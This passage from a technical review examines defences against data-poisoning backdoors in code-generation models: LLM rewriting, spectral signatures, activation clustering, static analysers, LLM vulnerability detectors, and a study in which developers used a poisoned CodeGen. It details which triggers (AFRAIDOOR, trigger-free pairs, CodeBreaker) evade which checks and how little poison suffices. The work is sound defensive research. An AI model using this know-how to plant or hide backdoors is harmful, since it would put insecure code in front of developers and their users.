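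Rewriting the code with a language model depends less on luck. Ye and colleagues gave ten models 100 poisoned samples for each attack. On average, rewriting disrupted 63.45% of the style triggers and 97.03% of the inserted ones. For style triggers, the rate ranged from 48% with a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to 77% with Llama 3 70B. Ye and colleagues call the Qwen model the most effective, but its 48% is the lowest rate of the ten.

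These percentages measure how many samples were disrupted, not how many attacks failed. If a curator rewrote a dataset with a 5% poisoning rate and removed 63% of the style triggers, about 1.8% of the data would still carry one. In the same study, poisoning 1% of the data gave attack success rates of 70% to 98% with CodeBERT. Rewriting might therefore leave a style-based backdoor largely intact, although the study did not include retraining a model on rewritten data.

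People also struggled to spot the style triggers. Ye and colleagues recruited 20 participants with computer science backgrounds and told half about backdoors in images and the other half about backdoors in language. The participants judged 50 code samples for each of nine triggers, and each group's verdict was its majority vote.

| Trigger | F1, group told about images | F1, group told about language |
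|---|---|---|
| Dead code | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Identifiers adapted to each program | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Simple change to an identifier | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Coding style | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The paper gives the poisoned share as 25%, or 10 samples, but 10 is only 20% of a set of 50. The published recall and precision figures fit 12 poisoned samples. Flagging every sample would then have given an F1 of 0.39, the same as the first group achieved for coding style. With so few poisoned samples, catching one more raises recall by eight points, so small differences mean little, but the gap between dead code and style is much too large to dismiss.

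### A pair with no trigger

None of these studies tested trigger-free samples, so the case against relying on the same checks to find them is based on reasoning rather than experiments. In the earlier certificate example, an ordinary request for a secure connection was paired with code that connects without checking the server's certificate.

Renaming the variables would leave the certificate check switched off, because the settings that control it belong to the library. Removing dead code would not remove the insecure lines, because they run every time. A language model that rewrites the code in a standard style without changing what it does would also keep the flaw.

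More fundamentally, searching for unusual text fails because a careless programmer could have written the same pair. A check that looks only at the text of one sample can't flag the attacker's version without also flagging the honest mistake.

CodeDetector would first pick out words that influence the model, such as "secure" and "connection". If inserting them into other requests did little harm, it would classify the dataset as clean. Otherwise, it would flag every pair about secure connections. In the earlier example, where 20 of 200 such pairs are poisoned, its precision would then be 10%.

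CodePurify has the same difficulty. Masking the word "connection" should sharply change the model's confidence whether the model has learned the secure answer or the insecure one. The entropy would then show that the request depends on one word, which is normal for a short description.

A planted trigger is not easy to hide. When Sun and colleagues used a very common word as a trigger in code search, the poisoned code looked natural but the backdoor worked poorly.

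KillBadCode might catch some trigger-free poison by accident. If the insecure code used a setting that is rare in the clean reference code, and the attacker repeated it often enough, that setting could be among the ten highest-scoring tokens. But the method would then have found the insecure code itself, which a static analyser can look for directly.

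## Checking the model's internal representations

A model converts each sample into vectors, or lists of numbers, as it processes it. If the model learns something from poisoned samples that it doesn't learn from clean ones, the vectors for the two kinds of samples may differ, even when the poisoned text looks ordinary. A curator can check for this by training a trial model on the suspect data and examining the vectors it computes.

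The two usual methods are spectral signatures, which rank samples along the main directions in which their internal representations vary, and activation clustering, which splits the samples into two groups. Both began as defences for classifiers. They need the training data as well as the model's internals, so someone who has only the finished model can't use them.

### How spectral signatures work

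The method comes from Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. It has six steps:

1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. Take a vector $R(x)$ for each sample $x$ from one of the model's later layers.
3. Subtract the mean vector $\hat{R}$ from each one.
4. Find the top singular vector $v$, the direction in which the centred vectors vary most.
5. Give each sample an outlier score, the square of its position along $v$:

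$$\tau(x) = \big((R(x) - \hat{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

6. Remove the samples with the highest scores and train the model again from scratch.

The curator usually removes 1.5 times as many samples as they expect to be poisoned, so the method depends on a guess about the poisoning rate. It removes samples even when the dataset is clean.

In a small example, two of ten samples are poisoned, and each sample's vector has two numbers. The mean is (1, 0), and the centred vectors vary most along the horizontal axis, so $v = (1, 0)$.

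| Samples | Vector | After subtracting the mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 clean | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 2 clean | (−1, 0) | (−2, 0) | 4 |
| 2 clean | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | 1 |
| 2 clean | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| 2 poisoned | (5, 0) | (4, 0) | 16 |

Removing the top three scores gets rid of both poisoned samples and one clean one.

Suppose the clean samples at (0, 1) and (0, −1) were at (0, 6) and (0, −6) instead. The vectors would vary most along the vertical axis, so $v$ would be (0, 1). The poisoned samples would score 0 and the four clean ones 36, so the method would remove only clean samples. The poisoned vectors have not moved, but the method misses them because the natural variation in the clean data now determines $v$.

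### When the poison stands out

Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoning rate, $\Delta$ the difference between the mean clean vector and the mean poisoned vector, and $\sigma^2$ an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. Tran, Li and Mądry proved that the method can separate the groups if

$$\|\Delta\|^2 \geq \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

"Separate" here means that some threshold along $v$ has less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean samples beyond it and less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned samples short of it. The first version of the example meets the condition because $\|\Delta\|^2$ is 25 and the right-hand side is 15. The second version fails it because the right-hand side rises to 540.

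Poisoned samples are harder to detect at low poisoning rates because a small group adds little to the overall variation. Along the line between the two means, the poison adds a variance of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2$, which must be large enough to distinguish from the natural variance. To meet the condition, the means must be about 5.5 $\sigma$ apart at a poisoning rate of 20%, 11 $\sigma$ at 5% and 24 $\sigma$ at 1%. The method can work at smaller distances, because the condition is sufficient rather than necessary and the constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary.

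A shared trigger helps meet this condition. If it shifts every poisoned vector in the same direction, the shift remains in the group's mean, whereas unrelated shifts would largely cancel out. *SCRUB-FL*, a 2026 paper on removing backdoors, gives the same explanation, describing poisoned vectors as more aligned with one another than with clean ones.

Training strengthens the effect because the trigger reliably predicts the attacker's output, so the model learns to give it weight. When Tran, Li and Mądry applied the method to raw images, the signal was too weak to detect, but it was clear in a later layer of the trained network. They poisoned one class of 5,000 images at a time, at rates of 5% and 10%, and in most runs the method left at most a handful of poisoned images. In the worst run it left 57 of 250, but retraining still removed nearly all of the backdoor's effect.

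They also merged cats and dogs into one class to increase natural variation, and the method still removed nearly all the poison. Code datasets are harder because a code generator's outputs are whole programs rather than class labels, so the curator has to rank all the examples together instead of examining one class at a time.

### How activation clustering works

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, started from the idea that a classifier gives clean and poisoned images the same label for different reasons. It labels a clean image "speed limit" because the image shows a speed limit sign, but it gives a poisoned image that label because the image shows a stop sign with the trigger on it. The two images should therefore produce different activations, the values that the network's units take for a given input.

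The curator trains a model on the suspect data, records the last hidden layer's activations for each sample and sorts the samples by label. Dimension reduction then compresses each sample's activations to about ten numbers, because distances between samples become less informative when there are very many dimensions. Finally, the k-means algorithm splits each label's samples into two groups.

K-means makes two groups whether or not there is any poison, so the curator still has to decide whether either group is suspect. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues tried three ways of doing this:

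- They compared the sizes of the groups. Poisoned classes split roughly in line with the poisoning rate, while clean classes split more evenly, at worst 70 to 30.
- They measured how well two groups fitted the data, using a standard statistic called the silhouette score.
- They trained a new model without the suspect group and used it to label that group. If the new model mostly disagreed with the existing labels, they treated the group as poisoned.

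The last of these was the most reliable but took the most work. On handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, the clustering separated poisoned from clean samples almost perfectly, with an F1 score at or close to 1. Clustering the raw digit images instead gave an F1 score of 0.16 at a poisoning rate of 10%.

These tests suited the method because the poisoned samples belonged to a different class from the one on their label. In trigger-free poisoning of a code generator, the description matches the task that the code performs, so there is no wrong label to detect.

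### Dead code and the choice of layer

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi found that the original spectral method worked poorly against their dead-code triggers, and made two changes. Because a structural change to a program can show up in several directions at once, they scored samples on the top $k$ singular vectors instead of one:

$$s(x) = \big\|(R(x) - \hat{R})\,V^{T}\big\|_2$$

The rows of $V$ are those $k$ vectors, and they settled on $k = 10$.

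They also compared two sources for $R(x)$. Their models had an encoder, which turns the input into vectors, and a decoder, which uses those vectors to write the output. The first source was the encoder's output, and the second was the context vectors, which are the weighted mixtures of encoder states that the decoder uses for each word it writes. The table shows percentage recall for the encoder output before the slash and for the context vectors after it.

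| Target, trigger and poisoning rate | seq2seq, Java | seq2seq, Python | code2seq, Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static, fixed, 1% | 99.6 / 0 | 100 / 56.6 | 0 / 64.5 |
| Static, grammatical, 1% | 3.9 / 0 | 99.8 / 35.7 | 0 / 34.2 |
| Static, grammatical, 5% | 99.9 / 100 | 100 / 99.9 | 6.0 / 96.0 |
| Dynamic, fixed, 5% | 48.2 / 99.8 | 99.9 / 92.4 | 12.9 / 96.7 |
| Dynamic, grammatical, 5% | 98.6 / 6.7 | 99.8 / 97.4 | 4.1 / 93.0 |

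Detection could catch nearly all the poison or almost none, depending on which layer was checked, and the better layer changed with the model and the attack. A curator who doesn't know the trigger can't tell in advance which layer to use. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi suggest that the encoder output failed in code2seq because it is a plain average over many paths through the program, which makes it uninformative.

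Removing most of the poisoned samples did not always stop the attack. In code2seq, with a static target and a grammatical trigger, the backdoor still worked on 31.6% of triggered inputs after the defense removed 96% of the poisoned samples. These tests also assumed that the defender knew the poisoning rate and removed 1.5 times that share of the data, so at least a third of the removed samples were clean.

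Python backdoors with dynamic targets rarely worked, yet the encoder output exposed almost every poisoned sample. The signal therefore seems to have come mainly from the dead code in the input, whether or not the model had learned to respond to it as the attacker wanted.

### Triggers that vary with the input

The AFRAIDOOR attack changes identifiers differently in each program, so its poisoned samples have less in common. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, compared it with the two dead-code triggers on 300,000 Python functions, 5% of them poisoned. They ran the spectral method on the output of CodeBERT's encoder for two tasks, summarizing a function and predicting its name. The table gives recall in per cent, averaged over $k = 1$, 2 and 3.

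| Trigger | Summaries, removing 5% | Summaries, removing 7.5% | Names, removing 5% | Names, removing 7.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dead code | 94.7 | 99.3 | 89.3 | 93.5 |
| Grammatical dead code | 95.0 | 99.7 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| AFRAIDOOR | 1.4 | 6.9 | 29.8 | 36.8 |

The paper's formula for these rates is the one for precision, but precision can't exceed 67% when the defender removes 7.5% of the data, so the figures must be recall.

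On summaries, the method caught less of AFRAIDOOR's poison than removing 5% of the samples at random, which would catch about 5% of it. After the clean-up, AFRAIDOOR still succeeded on 93% of inputs for summaries and 77% for names. The success rate of the dead-code triggers fell from 100% to between 8% and 15%, partly because the defence also blocked suspicious inputs to the finished model.

Detection also got harder with less poison. At a rate of 0.5%, the method found none of the grammatical triggers in either task.

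The newer study *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* found a different result for adaptive triggers. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the usual settings reduced the triggers' success rate on summaries to zero. The study used more singular vectors than Yang and colleagues and generally removed more of the data, which may explain the difference.

The paper tested 28 settings against nine combinations of trigger and poisoning rate. In five of the nine, the attack succeeded more often under the usual settings ($k = 10$, removing a share of examples equal to 1.5 times the poisoning rate) than under the best alternative. The paper counts six, but one of those is a tie on attack success. The largest difference was for a grammatical trigger at a 5% poisoning rate, which worked every time under the usual settings and 4% of the time under the best ones.

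A curator would struggle to repeat that, because the researchers picked the best settings after seeing how each attack turned out. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the attacks' average success rate after the clean-up was 11% with ten or more singular vectors, compared with 98% with three or fewer. The paper recommends using few vectors at higher poisoning rates, but the differences there were well within the margin of error. The clean-up also discards many clean samples. If it removes at least 10% of a dataset with 1% poison, at least nine in ten of the discarded samples are clean.

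Recall was a poor predictor of whether the attack survived (a rank correlation of 0.31). The share of the remaining data that was clean predicted it much better (0.76). A fixed trigger still worked 28% of the time when only 0.17% of the remaining samples were poisoned.

The researchers also tested a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder with 1% poison. Using 50 singular vectors instead of ten halved the success rates of the adaptive trigger (25% to 12.5%) and the grammatical one (100% to 50%), but the fixed trigger still worked every time. These results are weak evidence about newer models because the percentages are so round that very few test inputs were probably left after filtering.

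To see why the method failed, they compared the adaptive-trigger samples it missed with the ones it caught. The missed samples tended to be longer and more complex with CodeBERT's vectors, but shorter and simpler with CodeT5's. The main directions in the vectors therefore probably reflect the code's length and structure as well as the trigger, as in the second version of the two-dimensional example.

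Activation clustering did badly against all three triggers. When Yang and colleagues poisoned 5% of the dataset, the smaller cluster held 36% to 48% of the data, and at most 12% of that cluster was poisoned.

The published shares suggest that this happened because the biggest division in the data was something other than poison. In the summary task, the smaller group contained nearly all the samples with grammatical triggers and none of those with fixed triggers. In both cases the poisoned samples stayed together, but in the same group as more than 100,000 clean samples.

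### When the trigger is ordinary code

Schuster and colleagues tried both methods against their code-completion attacks, where the trigger was a security choice already in the developer's program. They gave the defender an unrealistic advantage by supplying samples from the attacker's poisoned files. The table shows the share of clean inputs that each method wrongly flagged, followed by its recall, both in per cent.

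| Model and insecure suggestion | Attack aimed at | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB | Every file | 81.0 / 86.0 | 83.2 / 80.0 |
| GPT-2, SSLv3 | Every file | 45.0 / 75.0 | 48.8 / 43.0 |
| GPT-2, ECB | One repository | 41.2 / 92.3 | 89.8 / 82.7 |
| GPT-2, SSLv3 | One repository | 42.9 / 73.0 | 57.2 / 57.0 |
| Pythia, ECB | Every file | 87.5 / 100 | 54.8 / 39.0 |
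| Pythia, SSLv3 | Every file | 33.6 / 100 | 20.5 / 98.0 |
| Pythia, ECB | One repository | 54.9 / 100 | 50.1 / 42.3 |
| Pythia, SSLv3 | One repository | 44.5 / 99.7 | 17.8 / 100 |

A method detects poisoning only if it flags poisoned inputs more often than clean ones. Spectral signatures did so in only two of the eight cases. Clustering did so in all eight, but it also flagged at least a third of the clean inputs each time.

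Even the best result, 100% recall with a 17.8% false-alarm rate, would be hard to use. In a set of 10,000 files with 100 poisoned, removing every flagged file would discard about 1,760 clean ones, and only about one flagged file in 19 would be poisoned.

The attack aimed at every file, which is the closest of these to trigger-free poisoning, was very effective for ECB in GPT-2. Spectral signatures flagged 80.0% of the poisoned inputs but also 83.2% of the clean ones, so an attack can succeed without leaving a visible spectral signature.

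### Results without a trigger

Improta tested both methods on trigger-free poisoning, with training sets of 1,200 pairs. The poisoned share rose from 5% to 20% in steps of 5 percentage points (60 pairs). The models were CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and AST-T5, which is similar in size to CodeT5+ but also uses the code's syntax tree.

The best F1 for spectral signatures was 0.34, with CodeT5+ at a poisoning rate of 20%. For activation clustering, the best scores were 0.34 with CodeT5+ and 0.40 with AST-T5. These scores are barely better than the 0.33 a curator would get at a 20% poisoning rate by flagging every sample.

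The paper gives precision and recall for the spectral method but not the counts behind them. With CodeT5+ at 5%, recall was 0.28 and precision 0.14. There were 60 poisoned samples, so the method caught about 17 of them and must have flagged about 120 samples in total. The next table extends this calculation to the other results, with the published F1 scores in brackets. The second column shows how many poisoned samples 120 random picks would include.

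| Poisoned samples | Expected by chance | CodeBERT | CodeT5+ | AST-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (5%) | 6 | 6 (0.07) | 17 (0.19) | 5 (0.07) |
| 120 (10%) | 12 | 6 (0.05) | 25 (0.21) | 10 (0.08) |
| 180 (15%) | 18 | 9 (0.06) | 45 (0.31) | 11 (0.07) |
| 240 (20%) | 24 | 4 (0.02) | 60 (0.34) | 30 (0.17) |

Nearly all the published figures are consistent with the detector flagging about 120 samples, a tenth of the dataset, whatever the poisoning rate. The exceptions are AST-T5 at 5% poisoning, with about 70 flagged samples, and CodeT5+ at 15%, with slightly over 100. The accuracy of 0.90 on clean data also fits, since flagging 120 of 1,200 clean samples misclassifies a tenth of them.

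Because of the quota, even a perfect ranking could catch only 120 of the 240 poisoned samples, for a recall of 50% and an F1 of 0.67. The usual rule, which removes a share of samples equal to 1.5 times the poisoning rate, would have flagged 360. The quota therefore explains part of the low recall at 20% poisoning, but the ranking was still far from the best possible.

The three models also behaved differently. CodeBERT's precision of 0.05 and recall of 0.10 at 5% are exactly what random flagging would give. At 20% it caught 4 poisoned samples where chance would catch 24, a gap too large to be bad luck. The poisoned samples must have been closer to the average than the clean ones, so removing the outliers would have left the dataset with a higher share of poison.

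On CodeT5+, spectral signatures consistently caught two to three times as many poisoned samples as random selection would. Improta correctly concludes that the method doesn't detect trigger-free poisoning reliably, but CodeT5+'s representations of the poisoned samples did differ in some way from those of the rest.

Clustering was unstable as well as inaccurate. Improta paired two dimensionality-reduction methods with two clustering algorithms, and none of the four combinations was consistently best. On clean data, accuracy ranged from 0.39 to 0.99 depending on the model and the combination. At the lowest accuracy, the method flagged about 730 of 1,200 clean samples as poisoned.

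### Trigger, model or layer

The study can't show whether the missing trigger caused these results, because it included no samples with a trigger. The only comparison is with other papers, which used different tasks, much larger datasets and different inputs to the encoder. A proper control would add an explicit trigger to the same descriptions and test the same models at the same rates.

For clustering, the missing trigger is not needed to explain the failure, since Yang and colleagues got poor results even with fixed dead code.

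Experiments on images give some support to the idea that the trigger matters for spectral signatures. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) studied a backdoor whose trigger does not appear in the poisoned training images. From 800 images, including 100 poisoned ones, the spectral signatures method flagged 135, but for most pairs of classes none of those were poisoned. Flagging 135 images at random would have caught about 17 poisoned ones. The paper attributes this result to the lack of separation between poisoned and clean images.

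Improta suggests that weak models are part of the problem, and CodeBERT did generate poor code. But the method also did little better than chance with AST-T5, which scored about 46 for closeness to the reference solutions, compared with about 48 for CodeT5+. Yang and colleagues also got good results with CodeBERT's encoder when the trigger was fixed dead code.

The small dataset may have played a part too. For a real dataset of $n$ samples, the guarantee by Tran, Li and Mądry requires $n$ to be at least of the order of

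$$\frac{d \log n}{\varepsilon}$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. With 700 numbers per vector, 1,200 samples and 5% poison, this comes to about 100,000. The theorem leaves the constant open, but 1,200 is still far too few to rely on it.

The most basic problem is that when a model writes code from a description, its encoder processes only the description, which trigger-free poisoning leaves unchanged. A clean pair $(x, y)$ and a poisoned pair $(x, y')$ therefore have the same vector $R(x)$ and the same outlier score, even though the insecure code can influence the encoder's weights during training. When a model summarises code, by contrast, its encoder processes the code itself, including any dead code an attacker has added.

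The signal the method detected in CodeT5+ must therefore have come from the descriptions, possibly from their topic. Only 375 of the dataset's pairs had an insecure version, and the descriptions in those pairs may have been more alike than the rest. If so, the method was partly detecting security-related requests, and its false alarms would include clean answers to similar requests.

Using vectors from the decoder after it has processed the training code would remove this obstacle. Improta did not try this with spectral signatures, but the results for code2seq show that the choice of layer can make a large difference. The experiments by Schuster and colleagues are less encouraging, because the spectral method did no better than chance even though GPT-2 had processed the insecure code itself.

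## Checking the code for vulnerabilities, by tool and by reader

Even without a trigger, the insecure code has to be in the dataset for a model to learn it. A curator can therefore search for the insecure code instead of a trigger, using a static analyser, a language model or a human reader. The same search can expose a backdoor in a code generator's training data, since those poisoned samples contain insecure code too. However, it also turns up accidental flaws.

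### How static analysis works

A static analyser checks code against a list of rules, the simplest of which describe a pattern in the code. In the earlier certificate example, a rule could match any connection with certificate checks switched off, regardless of the variable names or what the description asks for.

Other flaws depend on where data comes from. Cotroneo, De Luca and Liguori (2024), in *DeVAIC*, describe a function that takes a file name from a web address and opens that file. It checks only that the name isn't empty, so a visitor can request files outside the intended folder. Opening a file is harmless when the programmer chose the name, so a rule that matched every opened file would be useless. Taint analysis handles such cases in three steps:

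1. Mark data from outside as tainted at its source, such as the call that reads a web request.
2. Follow the data as the program stores it in variables and passes it between functions.
3. Raise an alarm if the data reaches a sink, an operation where hostile data can do harm, without first passing through a check that makes it safe.

A pattern rule can match code in one place, while taint analysis needs the whole data path. If a training sample contains a function that opens a file but not the code that reads the request, the analysis has no source to start from. This matters for poisoning because 13 of the 24 weaknesses in the PoisonPy dataset involve tainted data.

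### Fragments and scale

Cotroneo and colleagues doubted that static analysis could clean training data, because it takes time and the tools need complete programs. Improta, who had worked on their poisoning experiment, later used Semgrep because it matches patterns in raw source code and so can process fragments.

Code fragments do cause trouble for other tools. Of the 500 Python snippets collected from four AI assistants for the DeVAIC paper, 65 lacked an import statement. In one of these, which loaded stored data unsafely, the analysers Bandit, CodeQL and PyT reported nothing. Semgrep processed the snippet but also missed the flaw. The paper says that the first three tools can't build a syntax tree without the import. But Python code parses without it, so a likelier explanation is that the tools couldn't tell which library the function belonged to.

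The objection about time is weaker, because scanning a very large collection is expensive but possible. On one computer, the 500 snippets took Bandit less than a second, Semgrep about two minutes, PyT four minutes and CodeQL nine and a half minutes. At the same speed, Semgrep would take about 13 days on that computer to scan the 4.4 million functions that Improta and colleagues scanned. Nearly four billion files would take it at least 31 years, but a thousand computers could finish in under two weeks if the files were as short as the snippets.

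The choice of rules greatly affects how much a scan flags. Improta and colleagues found quality problems in about 5% of their functions, whereas an earlier study they cite found them in 39% to 97%. That study used Pylint, which most often flagged indentation and long lines. A curator looking for poison should use only security rules.

### Semgrep against trigger-free poison

Improta ran Semgrep's security rules over training sets of 1,200 pairs with different amounts of trigger-free poison. The table's counts for 15% poison are calculated from the published precision and recall.

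| Poisoned samples | Caught | Missed | Clean samples flagged | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 91 | – | – | – |
| 60 (5%) | 35 | 25 | 80 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 120 (10%) | 73 | 47 | 62 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| 180 (15%) | 110 | 70 | 52 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 240 (20%) | 149 | 91 | 38 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

In the same study, Semgrep did much better than the checks of internal representations, whose F1 never exceeded 0.40, even at 20% poisoning. Semgrep still missed about two in five poisoned samples at every poisoning rate.

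Recall hardly changed as the poison increased, while precision rose from 0.30 to 0.80. Most of that rise has nothing to do with Semgrep. If $p$ is the poisoning rate, $r$ is recall and $f$ is the share of clean samples that the tool flags, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

At 5% poisoning, $r$ was about 0.6 and $f$ was 7% (80 of 1,140 clean samples). If $p$ rose to 20% while $r$ and $f$ stayed the same, precision would rise to about 0.68.

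The rest of the rise came from a fall in the false-alarm rate to 4%, probably a by-product of the experiment's design. The training set stayed at 1,200 samples, so every poisoned sample replaced a clean one. If the clean one was the secure version of the same code, as in the 2024 experiment, then 240 replacements removed 53 false alarms. Semgrep would have flagged about 22% of those secure versions, compared with 4% of the other clean samples. That is plausible, because secure code for a risky operation often looks a lot like the insecure version. An attacker who only adds samples to a dataset would not remove these false alarms.

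The formula also gives a rough estimate of Semgrep's precision at a lower poisoning rate. Suppose 1% of a set of 10,000 samples is poisoned, recall is 0.6 and the false-alarm rate is 7%. Semgrep would catch 60 of the 100 poisoned samples and flag 693 clean ones, so its precision would be about 8%. This estimate is based on Improta's results, but the study did not test any rate between zero and 5%.

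The estimate is probably too pessimistic for a general dataset, because many of Improta's samples concern security-sensitive tasks, which often cause false alarms. In the 4.4 million ordinary functions, Semgrep flagged only about 1% for security faults. With that false-alarm rate, precision at 1% poisoning would be about 38%, and many of the other flagged functions would contain real flaws introduced by accident.

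Semgrep flagged 91 samples in the clean set and 115 in the set with 5% poison. A curator without a clean copy for comparison could not tell from the number of flags whether an attack had happened.

Removing every flagged sample might not stop the attack either. At 5% poisoning, 25 of the remaining 1,085 samples (2.3%) would still be poisoned. In the 2024 experiment, 20 poisoned samples (2.9% of a smaller set) made CodeT5+ give insecure answers to at least a third of the relevant prompts. Improta did not retrain a model on the cleaned data, so the effect of the clean-up on the attack is unknown.

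These figures come from ordinary insecure code. Recall could be far lower against an attack like CodeBreaker, whose insecure code was designed to get past scanners.

### Precision when flaws are common

The DeVAIC paper shows that high precision can be misleading. Three evaluators with security expertise judged 271 of the 500 snippets (54%) vulnerable. The researchers then added the missing imports and ran each detector. The detectors included three language models, which the researchers asked to identify any known weakness in each snippet.

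The table gives the published recall and precision in per cent. The last two columns are estimates calculated from those figures.

| Detector | Recall | Precision, 54% vulnerable | Clean snippets flagged | Precision if 1% were vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 58 | 91 | 7 | 8 |
| Bandit | 62 | 84 | 14 | 4 |
| CodeQL | 39 | 85 | 8 | 5 |
| DeVAIC | 92 | 97 | 3 | 22 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 67 | 85 | 14 | 5 |
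| GPT-4 | 71 | 71 | 34 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76 | 72 | 35 | 2 |

Semgrep's recall and false-alarm rate were almost the same in this test as in Improta's test at 5% poisoning. Its precision was 91% in this test but 30% in Improta's, because vulnerable code was much more common in this one. PyT, which only traces tainted data, had a precision of 96% but caught only 9% of the vulnerable snippets.

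DeVAIC was clearly the best tool. It searches the text with a set of patterns and doesn't need complete code. But Cotroneo and colleagues wrote its rules for 35 types of weakness and also ran the evaluation, so it might score lower in an independent test. They derived the rules partly from SecurityEval, one of the two collections behind PoisonPy, so a test on PoisonPy would overstate its performance. DeVAIC also slows down sharply on long inputs, taking 75 seconds for a text of 6,892 tokens.

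### Language models as detectors

A language model can analyse what a piece of code does, so it may detect a flaw that no rule describes. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had poor results in the table because each flagged about a third of the clean snippets. Those models are now old, and newer ones find far more flaws.

Yan and colleagues built a benchmark of 300 vulnerable code samples in 2026, with 20 samples for each of 15 types of flaw. Half were written to evade static analysis and half to evade GPT-4. They tested each model under two conditions. In the open condition, the model had to list up to three vulnerabilities in the code. In the named condition, they told the model the actual flaw and asked whether the code contained it. They call these conditions "zero-shot" and "one-shot", although "one-shot" normally means giving a model one worked example.

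The table shows the percentage of samples in which each model found the flaw.

| Model | Evades static analysis, open | Evades static analysis, named | Evades GPT-4, open | Evades GPT-4, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36.0 | 67.3 | 12.0 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 94.7 | 100 | 94.7 | 98.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.3 | 99.3 | 88.7 | 100 |

GPT-4 scored low on the second half partly because the researchers had created those samples to evade it. The newer models' high scores are more informative, because they show that code disguised from one generation of detectors can be easy for the next to detect. Old datasets are therefore worth scanning again.

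Naming the flaw in the prompt greatly improved detection for some types. Among the ten samples that accepted connections from every network and were designed to evade static analysis, GPT-5.4 found the flaw in three under the open condition and in all ten when the prompt named it. These differences are rough because each half has only ten samples per type, but they suggest that a curator gets better results by asking about specific weaknesses.

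Asking a model about more types of flaw also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the model wrongly answered yes to 1% of questions about clean samples, and its errors were independent, asking about 24 types of flaw would wrongly flag about 21% of those samples.

The benchmark can't show how often this happens, because all 300 of its samples are vulnerable. A detector that answered yes to everything would score 100% in the named condition, so the scores measure recall but not precision.

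Another part of the same paper provides a little evidence on false alarms. When the researchers used GPT-5 mini alone to judge the output of finished models, it wrongly classified 3 of 27 clean models as poisoned. They had told it to ignore one common coding pattern because clean models produced it so often. Each verdict covered many pieces of code, so these results can't be converted into a false-alarm rate for single training samples. A curator would need to measure that rate on trusted code before relying on such a detector.

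Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. By Yan and colleagues' figures, checking a short snippet once with GPT-5 mini cost roughly a hundredth of a cent. At that price, checking 4.4 million short functions for one flaw would cost a few hundred dollars, and longer functions would cost more.

### Human readers

People can review the samples a tool has flagged. In the example with 10,000 samples, reviewing all 753 flagged samples at two minutes each would take one reader about 25 hours. This could remove many false alarms but would not recover the 40 poisoned samples the tool missed.

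The reader needs to know what to look for. The three DeVAIC evaluators worked independently and disagreed on only about 2% of the 500 snippets. Less specialised readers do much worse. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 238 people, about nine in ten of them students, most of whom had done some paid programming. It asked them to identify the vulnerable lines in two snippets. 41% found a badly managed encryption key, only 18% found a mistake in the encryption itself, and 8% found both. These readers knew that something was wrong with the code, which a curator reading an unflagged sample would not. Earlier tests found that people also struggle to spot triggers based on coding style.

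Developers who use a poisoned code generator have the last chance to catch the insecure code. To find out whether they do, Oh and colleagues ran a laboratory study with 30 professional developers from three companies. The participants averaged ten years of programming experience, and 12 worked mainly in cybersecurity.

The researchers divided the participants into three groups of ten. One group used a generation tool, which produced a complete snippet from a description of the code they wanted. Another used a completion tool, which suggested the next piece of code as they typed. The third had no AI tool, but all three groups could search the web. Both tools ran on a version of CodeGen with 6.1 billion parameters. The participants did not know that the researchers had poisoned this model with the TrojanPuzzle method, using ordinary terms from the tasks as triggers.

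Each participant had three tasks in Python: encrypting social security numbers, retrieving student records from a database, and looking up the internet address of a domain by running a system command. The poisoned model suggested a fixed encryption key, the insecure ECB mode, a database query open to SQL injection, and a way of running the system command that let an attacker add others.

The table shows how many developers in each group submitted code with each flaw. The numbers in brackets show how many of them had accepted that code from the poisoned tool.

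| Flaw | Generation tool | Completion tool | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed key | 10 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (4) | 4 of 9 |
| ECB mode | 8 of 10 (8) | 3 of 10 (3) | 1 of 9 |
| SQL injection | 9 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (3) | 9 of 10 |
| Command injection | 7 of 10 (7) | 5 of 10 (3) | 2 of 10 |

One developer without a tool failed to complete the encryption task, so the first two rows have only nine results for that group.

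Across the four flaws, developers accepted the insecure code in 33 of 40 cases with the generation tool and 13 of 40 with the completion tool. Both totals include cases where the developer never saw the insecure suggestion. Many users of the completion tool began with code from the web, and the tool suggested nothing when they pasted in a complete example. Their lower rate therefore doesn't show that they were better at recognising insecure code.

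The generation tool's effect is clearest for encryption. Fisher's exact test, comparing the tool's users with the group that had no tool, gives a p-value of about 0.005 for ECB mode and 0.01 for the fixed key. The p-value for command injection is 0.07, but the study may have undercounted that flaw. Oh and colleagues classified one developer's answer as secure although it blocked only two special characters, which is not enough to prevent the attack. The tool made no difference for SQL injection, because nearly everyone wrote vulnerable queries even without it.

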